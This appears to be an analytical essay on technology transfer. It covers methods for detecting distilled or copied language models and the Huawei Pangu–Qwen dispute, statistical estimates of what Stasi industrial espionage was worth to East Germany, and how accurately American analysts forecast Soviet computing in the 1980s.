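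Even a small error rate can produce many false matches when a tester searches widely. The website Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million models. If one unrelated model in 10,000 produced a false match, a search through all of them would turn up about 290. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), which presents another weight-based method, lists such accidental matches as a question for further study.

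An accuser can also create a false match on purpose. Some methods compare how two models process chosen inputs, and *SELF* (2025) shows that choosing those inputs carefully can make unrelated models look related. In one demonstration, the chosen inputs made Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B look very similar to Meta's Llama2-7B, though neither model had changed.

None of this helps to detect distillation. Bin Adil and Aamir pointed out that a distilled student model shares no weights with its teacher, so comparing their weights cannot reveal the link.

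### Pangu and Qwen

The best-known public dispute over weights involved two Chinese companies. On 30 June 2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. On 4 July a group called HonestAGI posted a paper accusing Huawei of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights for others to build on, so the more damaging part of the charge was that Huawei had falsely claimed to have trained Pangu from scratch.

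*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares models by the numbers in their "attention" matrices. Models process text in a series of layers, each with four of these matrices, which control how the model relates one word to another. The researchers measured the spread (standard deviation) of the numbers in each matrix, traced how it changed from layer to layer, and correlated the resulting curves for pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.927 for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, while most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

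The method worked on models known to be derived from others. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama had almost the same curves as the original. So did a Qwen model that Alibaba had rebuilt from an ordinary model into a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Huawei would have had to make the same kind of change to turn Qwen2.5-14B into Pangu.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reported that the lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips.

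TMTPost (2025) reports that the accusers also found a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei replied that it had used other companies' open-source code under the usual rules, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code but weak evidence that it copied the weights, because a developer can run borrowed code and still train every weight itself.

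The statistical evidence is stronger, but it has gaps. Yoon and colleagues set no threshold for an accusation, did not estimate how often their method would flag an innocent developer, and compared only twelve models. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, which they attributed to shared training methods and facilities. Pangu's correlation of 0.927 is far above that of a typical pair but only slightly above the highest within the Qwen family. Huawei and Alibaba might have used similar data and methods, which would raise the correlation, but it is unclear whether this could raise it so far between models from different companies.

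The way the dispute unfolded made it harder to settle. The paper lists six authors, but TMTPost described an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survived. Bin Adil and Aamir complained that people argued for days about the 0.927 figure before anyone compared it with the range for unrelated models, and that no neutral party could rerun the calculation. They still used the same measurement as one of their four signals. Huawei could have answered the charge more convincingly by publishing copies of the model saved early in training, which would show whether it started from random numbers or from Qwen.

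### How much a student gains

Detecting distillation does not show that it improved the student model. Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher after a student had trained on just 32 answers, far too few to teach it much mathematics. To measure the benefit, researchers have to compare a student's results with and without training on the teacher's answers.

The same 24 students provide some of that evidence. Training on about 1,000 answers from GPT-OSS raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on 500 hard maths problems from 40 per cent to between 51 and 53 per cent. Training on the same number of answers from Llama raised it to only 43 per cent. Five students failed to improve on at least one of two maths tests. Four of the five were built from one small Llama model, which did not benefit from the two reasoning teachers that helped the others.

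Some gains look larger than they are because the student model started so low. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer than 1 per cent of school-level word problems before training. It solved 52 to 55 per cent after training on worked solutions from Gemini, Claude or GPT, but only 3 per cent after training on questions and answers alone. However, Rawat and colleagues found that Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the model solved 77 per cent on the same test. Much of the gain probably came from learning how to set out a solution, which a developer can teach without an American model. On harder problems, training on the American models' solutions raised scores only one to five points above training on questions and answers alone.

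Several experiments have found a limit to how much distillation improves a student model. In on-policy distillation, the teacher corrects the student's own attempts at a problem. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports that after this training, a student's success rate on a single attempt never exceeded what it could have reached before training by trying many times. The training made the student more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The smallest students also stayed furthest below the teacher.

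A stronger teacher does not always produce a stronger student. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a procedure that called a model between 3 and 85 times for each problem. More calls almost always improved the teacher, but the performance of a student with 1.7 billion parameters showed no clear trend. Training more of that student's parameters helped only a little, but a student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the teacher.

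*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) examined distillation during pre-training. A teacher with 1.7 billion parameters, the same size as the student, improved the student's accuracy by 4.3 per cent. Larger teachers, with 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, improved it by 3.5 and 2.8 per cent. All three teachers had trained on the same amount of text.

But *ForkLeft* (2026) found that students' gains were still rising with the strongest teacher it tested. Its students fill in many words at once, while their teachers write words in order. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter teacher with a stronger 30-billion-parameter one raised the average gain of an 8-billion-parameter student from 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points.

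These results come from student models with a few billion parameters, while DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion, so a ceiling caused by a small student's limits may not apply to V3. If a larger student can absorb more, the developers with the most chips and the best base models would gain the most from a given set of answers, much as the strongest Soviet industries made the best use of Western documents. To measure the gain for a leading Chinese model, its developer would have to train it twice, once with the answers from American models and once without.

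## Statistical studies of what stolen and imported technology was worth

Economists can't observe how a country would have done without its spies, so those who study espionage have compared industries instead. If an industry that spies reported on heavily then caught up with the West faster than one they reported on little, the difference is a clue to what the spying was worth. The most thorough study of this kind, Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), uses East German intelligence records for 1970–1989.

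### Sorting the spies' reports by industry

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, kept a database of what its informants in the West sent home, which survived the end of the regime by luck. In an earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) counted 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants. Each entry gives the date of arrival, the source and a few keywords that a Stasi evaluator chose. The typical informant sent four items, but one at the East German embassy in Washington sent 5,344.

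To link the items to the economy, Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned as many as they could to 16 industries. An item counted once for each industry its keywords matched. For example, an item whose keywords included "microelectronics", "plasma physics" and "crystal growing" counted once for electronics and once for chemicals. Two-thirds of the items they could place concerned electronics and computers. The method is crude, and it missed the 18.6 per cent of items that had no usable keyword. But when the economists split each item between industries in proportion to its keywords, the estimated effect of spying grew.

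### Measuring the gap

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of an industry's output that the number of workers and the amount of machinery do not explain. Glitz and Meyersson calculated it as

ln A = ln y − α ln k,

where A is TFP, y is output per worker, k is capital per worker and α is capital's share of output. They used output figures that Gerhard Heske had rebuilt from confidential East German statistics and converted into euros. The conversion was possible because many East German goods had a price in both currencies around the monetary union of 1990.

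For each industry, let G = ln(A of West Germany / A of East Germany). The main equation explains how G changes over three years:

ΔG = ρ(S/Y) + ηP − θG + λ + π + ε.

S is the number of reports about the industry that arrived in the previous three years, and Y is the industry's East German output in millions of euros. P is the difference between West and East German patent applications per unit of output, a stand-in for ordinary research. The term −θG allows for the tendency of industries that are far behind to catch up anyway. λ is a constant for each industry, π is a constant for each period, and ε is the unexplained remainder. If ρ is negative, industries that received more reports than usual later narrowed the gap.

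In the online appendix to the published paper, Glitz and Meyersson estimate ρ at −0.052, with a standard error of 0.012. A one-standard-deviation increase in reports, or 1.4 more per million euros of output, therefore narrowed the gap by about 7.3 percentage points over three years.

### Were the spies sent where gains were likely?

The Stasi chose where to place its informants. The equation would overstate the effect of spying if the Stasi favoured industries that were about to catch up anyway, and understate it if the Stasi favoured industries that were falling behind. The constants λ account for preferences that lasted the whole period, but not for a change of plan in, say, 1978.

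Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked for variation in the flow of reports that the Stasi had not planned. In one approach, they predicted each industry's later reports from where informants already active in 1970 were working that year, so the prediction could not be affected by where the Stasi later chose to recruit. The other approach used productive informants who stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired, changed jobs or feared arrest. This second approach would exaggerate the effect if West German counterintelligence concentrated on industries that were about to advance.

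The estimates of ρ were −0.072 and −0.120, so correcting for the Stasi's choices made spying look more valuable. With only 16 industries, the economists used a stricter test designed for small numbers of groups. By that test, estimates this far from zero would occur about 15 per cent of the time if spying had no effect, compared with 1 per cent for the main result, so they are much less certain.

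They also checked whether East German spying appeared to help countries that had never seen the reports. In the 2017 version, the spying did not significantly narrow West Germany's lead over any of 18 other developed economies, so the main result is less likely to come from some peculiarity of West German growth.

The result is more fragile in other respects. Over five years instead of three, ρ fell to −0.034 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The same happened when Glitz and Meyersson divided the reports by the number of workers instead of by output. Dividing by output is risky because a year of low output raises S/Y, and the recovery afterwards can look like a gain from spying. The term for the initial gap should remove some of this effect, and the result held when they used output from other years.

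### What the reports were worth

The published paper concluded that, without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. West German industry was roughly three times as productive on these measures, so East German productivity would have been about 29 per cent of the West German level instead of 33.

Earlier versions gave different headline figures, except the first draft (Glitz and Meyersson 2016), whose summary gave none. The June 2017 version estimated that the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger, and the August version (Meyersson and Glitz 2017) estimated 9.5 per cent larger. The last column of the table converts these figures into the measure used in 2020, treating "gap" as the West-to-East ratio.

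| Version | Effect of one standard deviation more reports | Headline figure without espionage | Fall in the East-to-West ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 6.6 points | None | Not given |
| June 2017 | 6.9 points | Gap 6.3 "percentage points" larger | 5.9% |
| August 2017 | 6.9 points | Gap 9.5% larger | 8.7% |
| 2020 | 7.3 points | Ratio 13.3% lower | 13.3% |

The estimated effect of a report hardly changed, so most of the difference comes from how the economists simulated an East Germany without spies. In June 2017 they used an equation for East German growth alone, in which each report had about half the effect it has in the main equation. They also assumed that without spies, East German firms would have done more research of their own. For the published figure they used the main equation and did not assume any extra research. The small rise from 6.9 to 7.3 comes from better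 estimates of capital's share in each industry.

The wording has also caused confusion. ITIF (2022), a Washington think tank, described the published 13 per cent as an increase in the gap, but when a ratio is 13.3 per cent lower, its inverse is 15 per cent higher. Since neither simulation is clearly the right one, a range of 6 to 13 per cent is safer to quote than the published figure alone.

East German TFP grew by about 4.6 per cent every three years, so the 13.3 per cent loss at the top of that range equals about nine years of growth, and the 5.9 per cent loss at the bottom equals about four. By this rough estimate, East German industry without spying would have been about as productive in 1989 as it actually was in 1980 or 1985.

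### A few good reports, and the industries that used them best

From 1980 the Stasi graded incoming material from one ("very valuable") to five. It graded 40 per cent of the items in the study and gave the top mark to 2.8 per cent of those, or about one item in ninety overall. In the 2017 version, a top-rated item narrowed the gap about 80 times as much as the average item. Items rated "valuable" or "average", which made up most of the graded material, had no measurable effect. Items of "low value" also seemed to help, so the grades were an imperfect guide. Still, the pattern fits the Soviet officials' view that only 5 to 10 per cent of the requests they met were highly significant.

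Industries close to the West German level gained most from each report. The estimate of ρ was −0.388 in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap, −0.128 and −0.065 in the middle two quarters, and −0.032, not statistically distinguishable from zero, in the quarter with the largest gap. Glitz and Meyersson attributed this pattern to absorptive capacity.

But an industry could be near the frontier without being high-technology. On the published figures, the four industries with the smallest gaps were food, petroleum refining, mining, and energy and water, while electronics was among the four furthest behind. Electronics received 5.3 reports per million euros of output, compared with about 0.2 in the four industries with the smallest gaps, so a high value per report in those four did not necessarily add up to a large total gain.

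In the 2017 simulation, West German electronics was 5.2 times as productive as East German in 1989, and would have been 6.6 times as productive without espionage. It assumed that an espionage report was worth the same in every industry, so it probably overstates the benefit to electronics if reports were worth less to industries far behind. Even with espionage, the gap in electronics was wider in 1989 than in 1972.

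### Did spying replace research?

In *Science and the Stasi* (2009), the historian Kristie Macrakis argued that East German spying was efficient but failed to make the country a leader in technology. She had spent more than a decade studying the Stasi's databases (Georgia Tech, *Cold War Espionage Paid Off—Until it Backfired*, 2017). She accepted that spying saved a great deal of research money, but argued that each smuggled document made the country more dependent on the next and weakened its own drive to innovate, which mattered most in a field that moved as fast as computing.

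In remarks quoted by OODA Loop, Macrakis said that East Germans early on reverse-engineered the IBM 360, the leading mainframe computer of the 1960s, and that by 1973 the company Robotron was building up to 100 computers a year. But the leadership then decided to make advanced memory chips, which needed far more informants and embargoed equipment, and she called the result "a fiasco".

The process could be slow. In November 1986 the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered some of this material in May and June 1988 and the manufacturing technology that September, 22 months after the request. By then Western and Japanese companies were already working on the next generation. The Stasi had a branch office on Carl Zeiss Jena's premises, so poor communication with the spies is unlikely to explain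 the delay.

Glitz and Meyersson found statistical support for Macrakis's claim about research. In the published appendix, one extra report per million euros of output went with 0.144 fewer East German patent applications per million euros over the next three years, a large fall from an average of about 0.31. West German patenting did not change. But patents are only a rough measure of research, and a company that has copied a foreign process has less to patent even if its engineers are just as busy.

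The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Glitz and Meyersson called the programme a success because East Germany would have been poorer without it, while Macrakis judged it against the leadership's ambition to lead the world in computing. Meyersson himself told *Science* that espionage was "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader. They disagree mainly about the long run. If stolen technology slowly weakens a country's laboratories, much of the damage would fall outside the three-year periods in the main equation, and the weaker five-year result is consistent with that.

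The study gives little support to the headline of Harvard Business Review's 2016 interview with Meyersson, *Industrial Espionage Is More Effective Than R&D*. The study's equation measures research only by patents, and its estimate for patents is indistinguishable from zero. It is implausible that research itself had no effect. ITIF (2020) repeated an estimated return of more than 500 to 1, based on a programme costing €11 million. That cost seems to cover only operating expenses, and it leaves out what East German companies spent turning the documents into products.

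### A victim's loss is not the thief's gain

For thefts that mostly benefited China, economists have better data on the victims than on the recipients. Kao and Tadepalli's *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (2026) covers 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American companies between 1995 and 2024, 80 per cent of which benefited China. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by about 40 per cent within five years. Companies that spies targeted unsuccessfully had no such fall, which suggests that the thefts caused the losses.

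American exports in the affected industries also fell by about 40 per cent over ten years, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China's share of world exports rose as a result. They were less sure of the export findings, because Chinese exports grew even in industries where the spying had failed. Chinese companies could also have gained in their home market, which export figures do not cover. Still, an analyst who estimated China's progress from the victims' losses would be assuming a transfer that the trade data do not show.

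### Western machines in Soviet factories

Economists had argued over a similar question about legal purchases in the 1970s. *The SRI-WEFA Soviet Econometric Model* (Green, Guill and colleagues, 1977) documents a computer model of the Soviet economy built for the Pentagon's research agency. Donald Green and Herbert Levine, two of the economists on the project, concluded from the model that imported Western equipment contributed disproportionately to Soviet growth. The answer mattered to officials deciding whether to sell the Soviets more machines.

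Weitzman (1979), in *Technology Transfer to the USSR*, reanalysed the same data for 1960–1975. He assumed that output depended on labour and on

K = Kd + wKi,

where Kd is domestic capital, Ki is capital imported from the West, and w is how many roubles' worth of domestic machinery one rouble's worth of imported machinery could replace. If w equals 1, Western machines were nothing special. If Green and Levine were right, w should be well above 1.

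Weitzman could not reject w = 1 for Soviet industry as a whole, for petroleum or for machine building. In chemicals he could reject it in only one version of the equation, a poor one in which adding capital appeared to reduce output. He wrote that he was "unable to detect any influence of Western technology on the Soviet economy".

This does not show that Western machines made no difference. In one version for all industry, the data were compatible with any value of w from −48 to 1,000, the highest value he tried. Imported machinery was about 2 per cent of the capital stock in 1975. Even if it was twice as productive as Soviet machinery, it would have raised the effective capital stock by 2 per cent and output by perhaps 0.6 per cent. He could not have detected an effect that small with sixteen years of annual figures.

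The small share can also make imported capital look more productive than it is. Some equations treat imported and domestic capital separately, each with its own exponent. If the exponents are 0.05 for imported capital and 0.30 for domestic, an extra rouble of imported machinery appears more than eight times as productive as an extra rouble of domestic capital, because there is so little imported capital. Weitzman objected to this form for that reason. When he used it anyway, the exponent for imports was significantly positive in only one of eight attempts.

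The economists Brada and Hoffman thought both sides had asked too narrow a question. They believed Western machines mattered mainly because they made the Soviet workers and machines around them more productive, and their estimates supported this. The CIA, however, concluded in *Longer Leadtimes* (1984) that imported plant had fallen far short of its potential, largely because the Soviets took so long to buy it and put it to use. Slow installation would also make any benefit harder to find in data that end in 1975.

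### From an average to one breakthrough

An analyst can use an average across industries to set expectations before looking at a particular case. East German spying brought a real but limited gain, and most reports contributed nothing measurable. A document that a rival has obtained is therefore most likely worth close to nothing, with a small chance that it is very valuable. To find out which, the analyst needs evidence about the case, such as the Soviet records of which papers on the F-18 radar the designers had used.

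The 13.3 per cent figure also does not mean that spying explains 13.3 per cent of any one East German product, since one chip might have been a complete copy and another wholly domestic. Productivity is also a poor measure of whether a country has succeeded in making something for the first time, because a factory can produce one excellent chip at ruinous cost. "Military technology" was the second most common keyword in the Stasi's database, but weapons were not among the 16 industries, so the study does not measure the value of stolen military secrets.

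East Germany was also a planned economy under a trade embargo. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, acknowledged that this limits how far the findings apply elsewhere, but suggested they were still relevant to centralised states such as China.

Artificial intelligence is a single industry, so comparing industries would not isolate the effect of distillation on Chinese models, but researchers could compare skills. They could use the American companies' logs to identify the skills Chinese developers collected answers about, then use benchmarks to test whether the Chinese models closed the gap with American models faster in those skills than in others. The researchers would face the same difficulty as Glitz and Meyersson, because developers presumably collect answers about skills they already plan to improve.

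## Forecasts of Soviet technology in the 1980s and the biases behind them

Glitz and Meyersson could estimate the value of East German spying because the Stasi's files had survived and they already knew the outcome. American analysts in the 1980s had to forecast whether Soviet technology, with all its Western help, would catch up with the West. Computing is the best field for checking their forecasts because the Soviet Union had chosen to copy American computers, so analysts could compare each copy's date with its original's.

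### The decision to copy IBM

Soviet scientists built electronic computers almost as early as Western scientists did, but Soviet factories fell behind in making them. The CIA forecast early on that with Western equipment and know-how, the Soviet Union might by 1975 make a computer good enough for economic planning. Even then, it would be a copy of a machine that American industry had mastered in 1964.

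In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers, from small to large, that could all run the same programs. The Soviet government announced its own family, called Ryad ("series"), in 1967, and five East European allies joined the project in 1969. By then the designers had settled on the IBM 360 as their model. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) attributed the choice mainly to a wish to avoid risk. IBM's design had already succeeded, other Western companies had adapted it, and it came with a large stock of software.

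The CIA found that IBM's public and company-owned documents had helped the programme's designers more than IBM's machines had. The Soviets also owned some legally exported IBM computers, which entitled them to join SHARE, a users' group that exchanged programs. Time magazine traced the programme to KGB agents who had "evidently" smuggled an IBM 360 out of West Germany in the late 1960s, a theft that may have happened but explains little about the programme.

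Copying took more work than the designers expected. These computers carried out each instruction as a series of small stored steps, called microcode, which had to match the speed of the circuits. Ryad computers used different circuits from the IBM 360, so IBM's microcode was practically useless to them. The Soviets apparently tried to use it anyway in their first model, which may explain its early failures. They then had to write their own.

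Soviet designers also copied at least one Western idea that the West was abandoning. American articles had praised circuit boards with many layers, and the designers of a large Ryad model used 12. American engineers rarely used more than four because extra layers meant more defective boards.

Adapting IBM's operating software took about as long as IBM had taken to write it. Young programmers found the work tedious, and some computer operators needed dictionaries because the system's messages were still in English. The CIA's earlier *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* had reported that the project was at least three years behind schedule, although it was meant to save time and money.

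The first two generations of Ryad computers each arrived seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey in a computing journal, describes the family as "effectively a reverse engineering" of the IBM 360, backward by Western standards but of considerable economic and political importance to the countries that made it.

Soviet engineers copied chips as well. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, most Soviet integrated circuits could be traced to a Western original. The Soviet version of Intel's 8080A processor, the KR580IK80A, even kept the American part number. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) listed 20 types of Soviet microprocessor and found that the copies came four to seven years after the originals. Engineers had to adapt each design to what Soviet factories could make, so the copies were not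 exact.

### What analysts predicted

In November 1981 the CIA and other agencies completed the special estimate that attributed better missile bearings to imported machine tools. They wrote that reliance on Western technology was locking the Soviets into "a permanent lag behind the West", especially when they copied whole systems, as they had with general-purpose computers. Copying also deprived them of the understanding that comes from original research. But the analysts thought that Soviet weapons would have improved more slowly without Western technology.

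Two years later, the agencies compared Soviet and Western military technology as a whole in the estimate NIE 11-12-83. Its first volume is attached to the National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984). The agencies judged that Soviet technology lagged by about five years overall and expected the gap to narrow further but not close by the 1990s. In computing, they put the lag at five to fifteen years and thought it might be growing.

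The table sets these forecasts, and three others, beside what followed.

| Assessment | Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| CIA on Ryad, June 1980 | In the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would use computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s | Roughly right for the machines in wide use, but the newest models probably followed later IBM designs |
| Special estimate, November 1981 | Copying whole systems brings a permanent lag | The lag lasted until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 |
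| NIE 11-12-83, 1983 | The overall military gap narrows but does not close | It did not close, and in computing it grew |
| CIA on computing, March 1985 | The Soviets fall further behind through the 1980s | They did |
| Defense Department white paper, September 1985 | The chip gap widens as chips become too complex to copy | It widened |

The forecasts about computing were mostly accurate. The CIA did not expect a Soviet supercomputer before 1985, and the Elbrus-2 passed its official tests that year, nine years after the first American Cray-1. The Cray-2, which also appeared in 1985, was more than ten times as fast. Intel began selling its 486 processor in 1989. When the Soviet Union dissolved two years later, its factories were still not mass-producing a copy of the previous model, the 386. East Germany, the bloc's most ambitious chip-maker, showed a sample one-megabit memory chip in 1988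 but never mass-produced it.

Some forecasts overestimated the Soviets. CIA analysts expected a Soviet copy of the VAX, a popular American minicomputer, by the end of 1985, but the best-known version reached production around 1987. They also saw an even chance of a major Soviet breakthrough in a field such as optical computing, which uses light instead of electric current, but no such breakthrough came.

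The 1983 forecast of a narrowing gap is harder to judge because the analysts compared the Soviet Union with the United States but, as they acknowledged, had not studied future American advances. They also said they were uncertain about where the Soviets currently stood, how fast each side was moving, and how much technology transfer would contribute. Outside American experts had helped to compare the two countries in only four fields, and the analysts had inferred some of the other ratings.

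Even the apparent narrowing of the Soviet lag in microelectronics depended on what analysts measured. In 1983 they believed that the lag had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and had since shrunk to three to five. In 1985 the Pentagon put it at four to six. The CIA's dates for microprocessors show no such change. The earliest Soviet microprocessors on its list appeared in 1976, five years after Intel's first, and later copies still lagged by four to seven years. The estimate of 10 to 12 years may have described the whole industry, including its factories, rather than the first appearance of a product.

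That distinction matters because making one good chip is much easier than making millions. Companies outside the Communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller, or about 60,000 to 600,000. The agency thought that taking quantity and quality into account would add several years to most of its estimates of the Soviet lag.

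### A shortcut and a trap

In the 1983 estimate, the agencies wrote that Western technology gave the Soviets better weapons sooner and at lower cost. They also wrote that adopting Western designs would "reinforce their position of technological inferiority".

Copying can narrow a technology gap but can't close it. A country that only copies will end up about as far behind as the time it takes to copy a new product. If it starts 11 years behind and needs five years to copy each product after it appears, its gap will shrink to about five years and stay there. If each new product takes longer to copy than the last, the gap will widen again. The Pentagon predicted this for chips, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and then master the manufacturing steps.

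A copier's lag is permanent only if it never learns enough to design its own products. Tupolev's engineers copied the B-29 and then designed better bombers. Building to a rival's standard need not cause a lag either. Gene Amdahl, who had been the chief designer of the IBM 360, left IBM and founded a company that in 1975 began selling computers that ran IBM's software faster than IBM's own machines did. His success does not show that the Soviets could have done the same, because he knew the design exceptionally well and could buy American components.

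CIA analysts in 1985 mainly blamed Soviet institutions for technological delays. Factory managers had production quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new product, secrecy kept engineers from learning about each other's work, and design institutes produced machines that factories could not make. Soviet officials also worried that computers might help people evade control of information. These problems would have delayed original designs as well as copies.

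What happened at a factory in Yerevan supports this explanation. The Soviets bought it from a Japanese company to make plated-wire memory, which stored data in a magnetic film on fine wires. The company handed it over in December 1976, and the plant could in theory make 120 million bits of memory a year. In the first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5 per cent of its capacity for that period, because the Soviet metals were too poor. The design was also already going out of use, and the Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory in the year it delivered the plant.

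Soviet industry was already behind when it adopted IBM's designs, which also suggests that copying was not the original cause of the lag. The Soviets did not do noticeably better when they relied less on a foreign model. The Elbrus series was far more of a Soviet design than Ryad, though its architecture resembled that of a 1970 computer from the American company Burroughs, and its supercomputer was still nine years late.

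But copying could have made the lag harder to escape. Sergei Lebedev, who designed the most powerful Soviet computer of the 1960s, the BESM-6, opposed the decision to follow IBM. Once the Ryad designers chose IBM's architecture, they had to keep later machines compatible with it. Their investment in factories, programs and training also had to pay for itself, which the CIA expected to take about seven years. The 1981 estimate was right about the lag, but it did not prove that copying had caused it, because nobody can know how the Soviet industry would have done with Lebedev's approach.

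### How each view supported a policy

American officials who wanted stricter export controls could use either view. If copying was helping the Soviets catch up, controls would slow them down. The CIA made this argument in a public 1982 paper, also issued that year as the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology*. It warned that the West's technical superiority was eroding and called stopping Soviet acquisitions one of the most urgent issues facing the Free World.

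If copying had instead left the Soviets dependent, controls would hurt them more. The Pentagon warned in 1985 that the Soviets' technology, though adequate, would become obsolete if they could not keep up with Western innovation. It concluded that Western governments should deny them the documents and equipment that would help them keep up.

The secret estimate of 1981 was more cautious about what controls could achieve. According to the estimate, Western countries acting together might slow improvements in Soviet weapons by the late 1980s or early 1990s, but even complete economic sanctions had little chance of markedly affecting Soviet military power for most of a decade. The United States acting alone would have little effect, because the Soviets had too many other suppliers.

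The estimates could also support higher military spending. In 1983 the agencies thought the Soviet Union was spending about twice as much as the United States on military research. They predicted the Soviets would not catch up by the 1990s "if the United States sustains a strong program." An official who wanted a larger research budget could cite the Soviet effort as the danger and the forecast as evidence that spending would work.

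There was also a case for letting the Soviets copy some things. The 1981 estimate noted that Western analysts understood copied designs better and could evaluate them more easily, and in 1983 the agencies added that copying could leave Soviet weapons open to Western countermeasures. Neither estimate recommended tolerating any copying, but the agencies' job was to assess the Soviet Union, not to write American policy.

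### Mirror-imaging

The American timetable had misled forecasters of the first Soviet atomic bomb, and in the 1980s analysts still measured Soviet progress against American progress. The CIA dated Soviet advances in computing by when a Soviet product first did the same job as an American one. This worked well for the Ryad computers, which the Soviets had designed to do the same job as American machines, but it could not measure progress on products designed for other jobs.

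The 1983 analysts knew about the problem. They noted that a weapon could be adequate even if its technology lagged, and that their ratings did not reflect what Soviet officials thought of their own weapons. They also estimated that the Soviets put new computer technology into service in weapons six years faster than the Americans did, on average. By that estimate, a five-year lag in the laboratory would disappear by the time a weapon was in use, but a fifteen-year lag would shrink only to nine years.

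When analysts had no Soviet evidence, they sometimes assumed that the Soviets would follow another country's path. *Watching the Bear*, edited by Haines and Leggett, collects papers from a 2001 conference on the CIA's record. Its chapter on science and technology gives the example of a 1949 memorandum on Soviet air-to-air missiles, in which analysts simply extrapolated from missiles that the Germans had been developing.

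### Seeing only what was caught

Western governments learned about Soviet acquisitions when customs officers stopped a shipment, a spy defected or a source supplied documents, so what they learned depended partly on where people were looking. In 1981 the agencies noted that the illegal sales they had detected were particularly heavy in chip-making equipment, and took this as a sign of Soviet priorities. They were probably right, because the Soviet shopping list later showed the same interest. But exporters needed licences for this equipment and officials were watching for it, so they were likely to find more of it than of other goods.

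Analysts could also recognise a copy more easily than an original. The CIA had found American models for many of the 20 Soviet microprocessors and expected to find more "in time". But at least one, the K587, showed that Soviet engineers could design their own, and American specialists knew this only because an American company had received one in 1978 and examined it. Analysts who assume that every unexamined chip is a copy will overestimate the share of copies.

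### Relying on the rival's own claims

The Pentagon's figures for how much money Western technology saved the Soviet Union came largely from Soviet officials who had reasons to exaggerate or understate them. Soviet computer-makers' claims about their machines had a similar weakness. Publications often listed the SM-1 minicomputer's speed as 250,000 operations a second and the SM-4's as 800,000. The CIA found figures of 130,000 and 215,000 elsewhere in Soviet literature and considered them more realistic.

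For Ryad-2, the analysts had to rely on published specifications. They warned that nobody had confirmed any of the figures by examining a machine, and they thought most were too optimistic. Accepting the figures would have led them to underestimate the Soviet lag.

### Incentives to expect the worst

Officials have an incentive to overestimate a rival's weapons, because doing so may bring a larger budget, while an underestimate can get them blamed for a disaster. Haines and Leggett's volume includes an early example from March 1948, when General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, sent a cable warning of war. The historian Donald Steury argues that Army leaders seized on it to justify more defence spending. CIA analysts thought the Soviets were unlikely to start a war deliberately.

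Laser weapons are the clearest technical example from the 1980s. The 1983 analysts thought the Soviets might begin deploying lasers on ships and mobile ground launchers in the late 1980s, and would probably be able to test a prototype space-based weapon by the early 1990s. In 1989 a group of American scientists and members of Congress visited the laser site at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan, which American officials had described as a possible threat to satellites. The visitors judged its lasers far too weak to be weapons. They saw only one site, but the Soviet Union never deployed the space-based weapon the analysts had in mind.

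Not every estimate leaned that way. The same analysts thought the Soviets were unlikely to make an unexpected breakthrough of great military importance in the next ten years, and they were right. The CIA also corrected its forecasts. In 1981 it projected that Soviet defence spending would keep growing by about 4 per cent a year, but by 1983 it had concluded that growth since 1976 had been closer to 2 per cent.

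James Noren, who had analysed the Soviet economy for the CIA, argued in Haines and Leggett's volume that the agency's work restrained a general tendency to exaggerate the threat. He thought American defence spending would have been much higher without the CIA's estimates of Soviet spending. Nobody can test that claim directly, and he was defending work he had helped to do.

### Contempt for the rival's science

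Time described the Communist system as "especially stultifying" for computing and presented the Ryad computers as stolen. Soviet institutions did hold computing back, but the article did not show readers how much work Soviet and East German engineers had done to make the design run on different circuits.

The secret reports rated Soviet technology more highly. In 1983 the agencies judged the Soviet Union to be ahead in chemical weapons and parts of millimetre-wave radar, and strong in titanium, explosives and ramjet engines. The Pentagon thought Soviet engineers had trouble with turning advanced devices into products, not with basic research.

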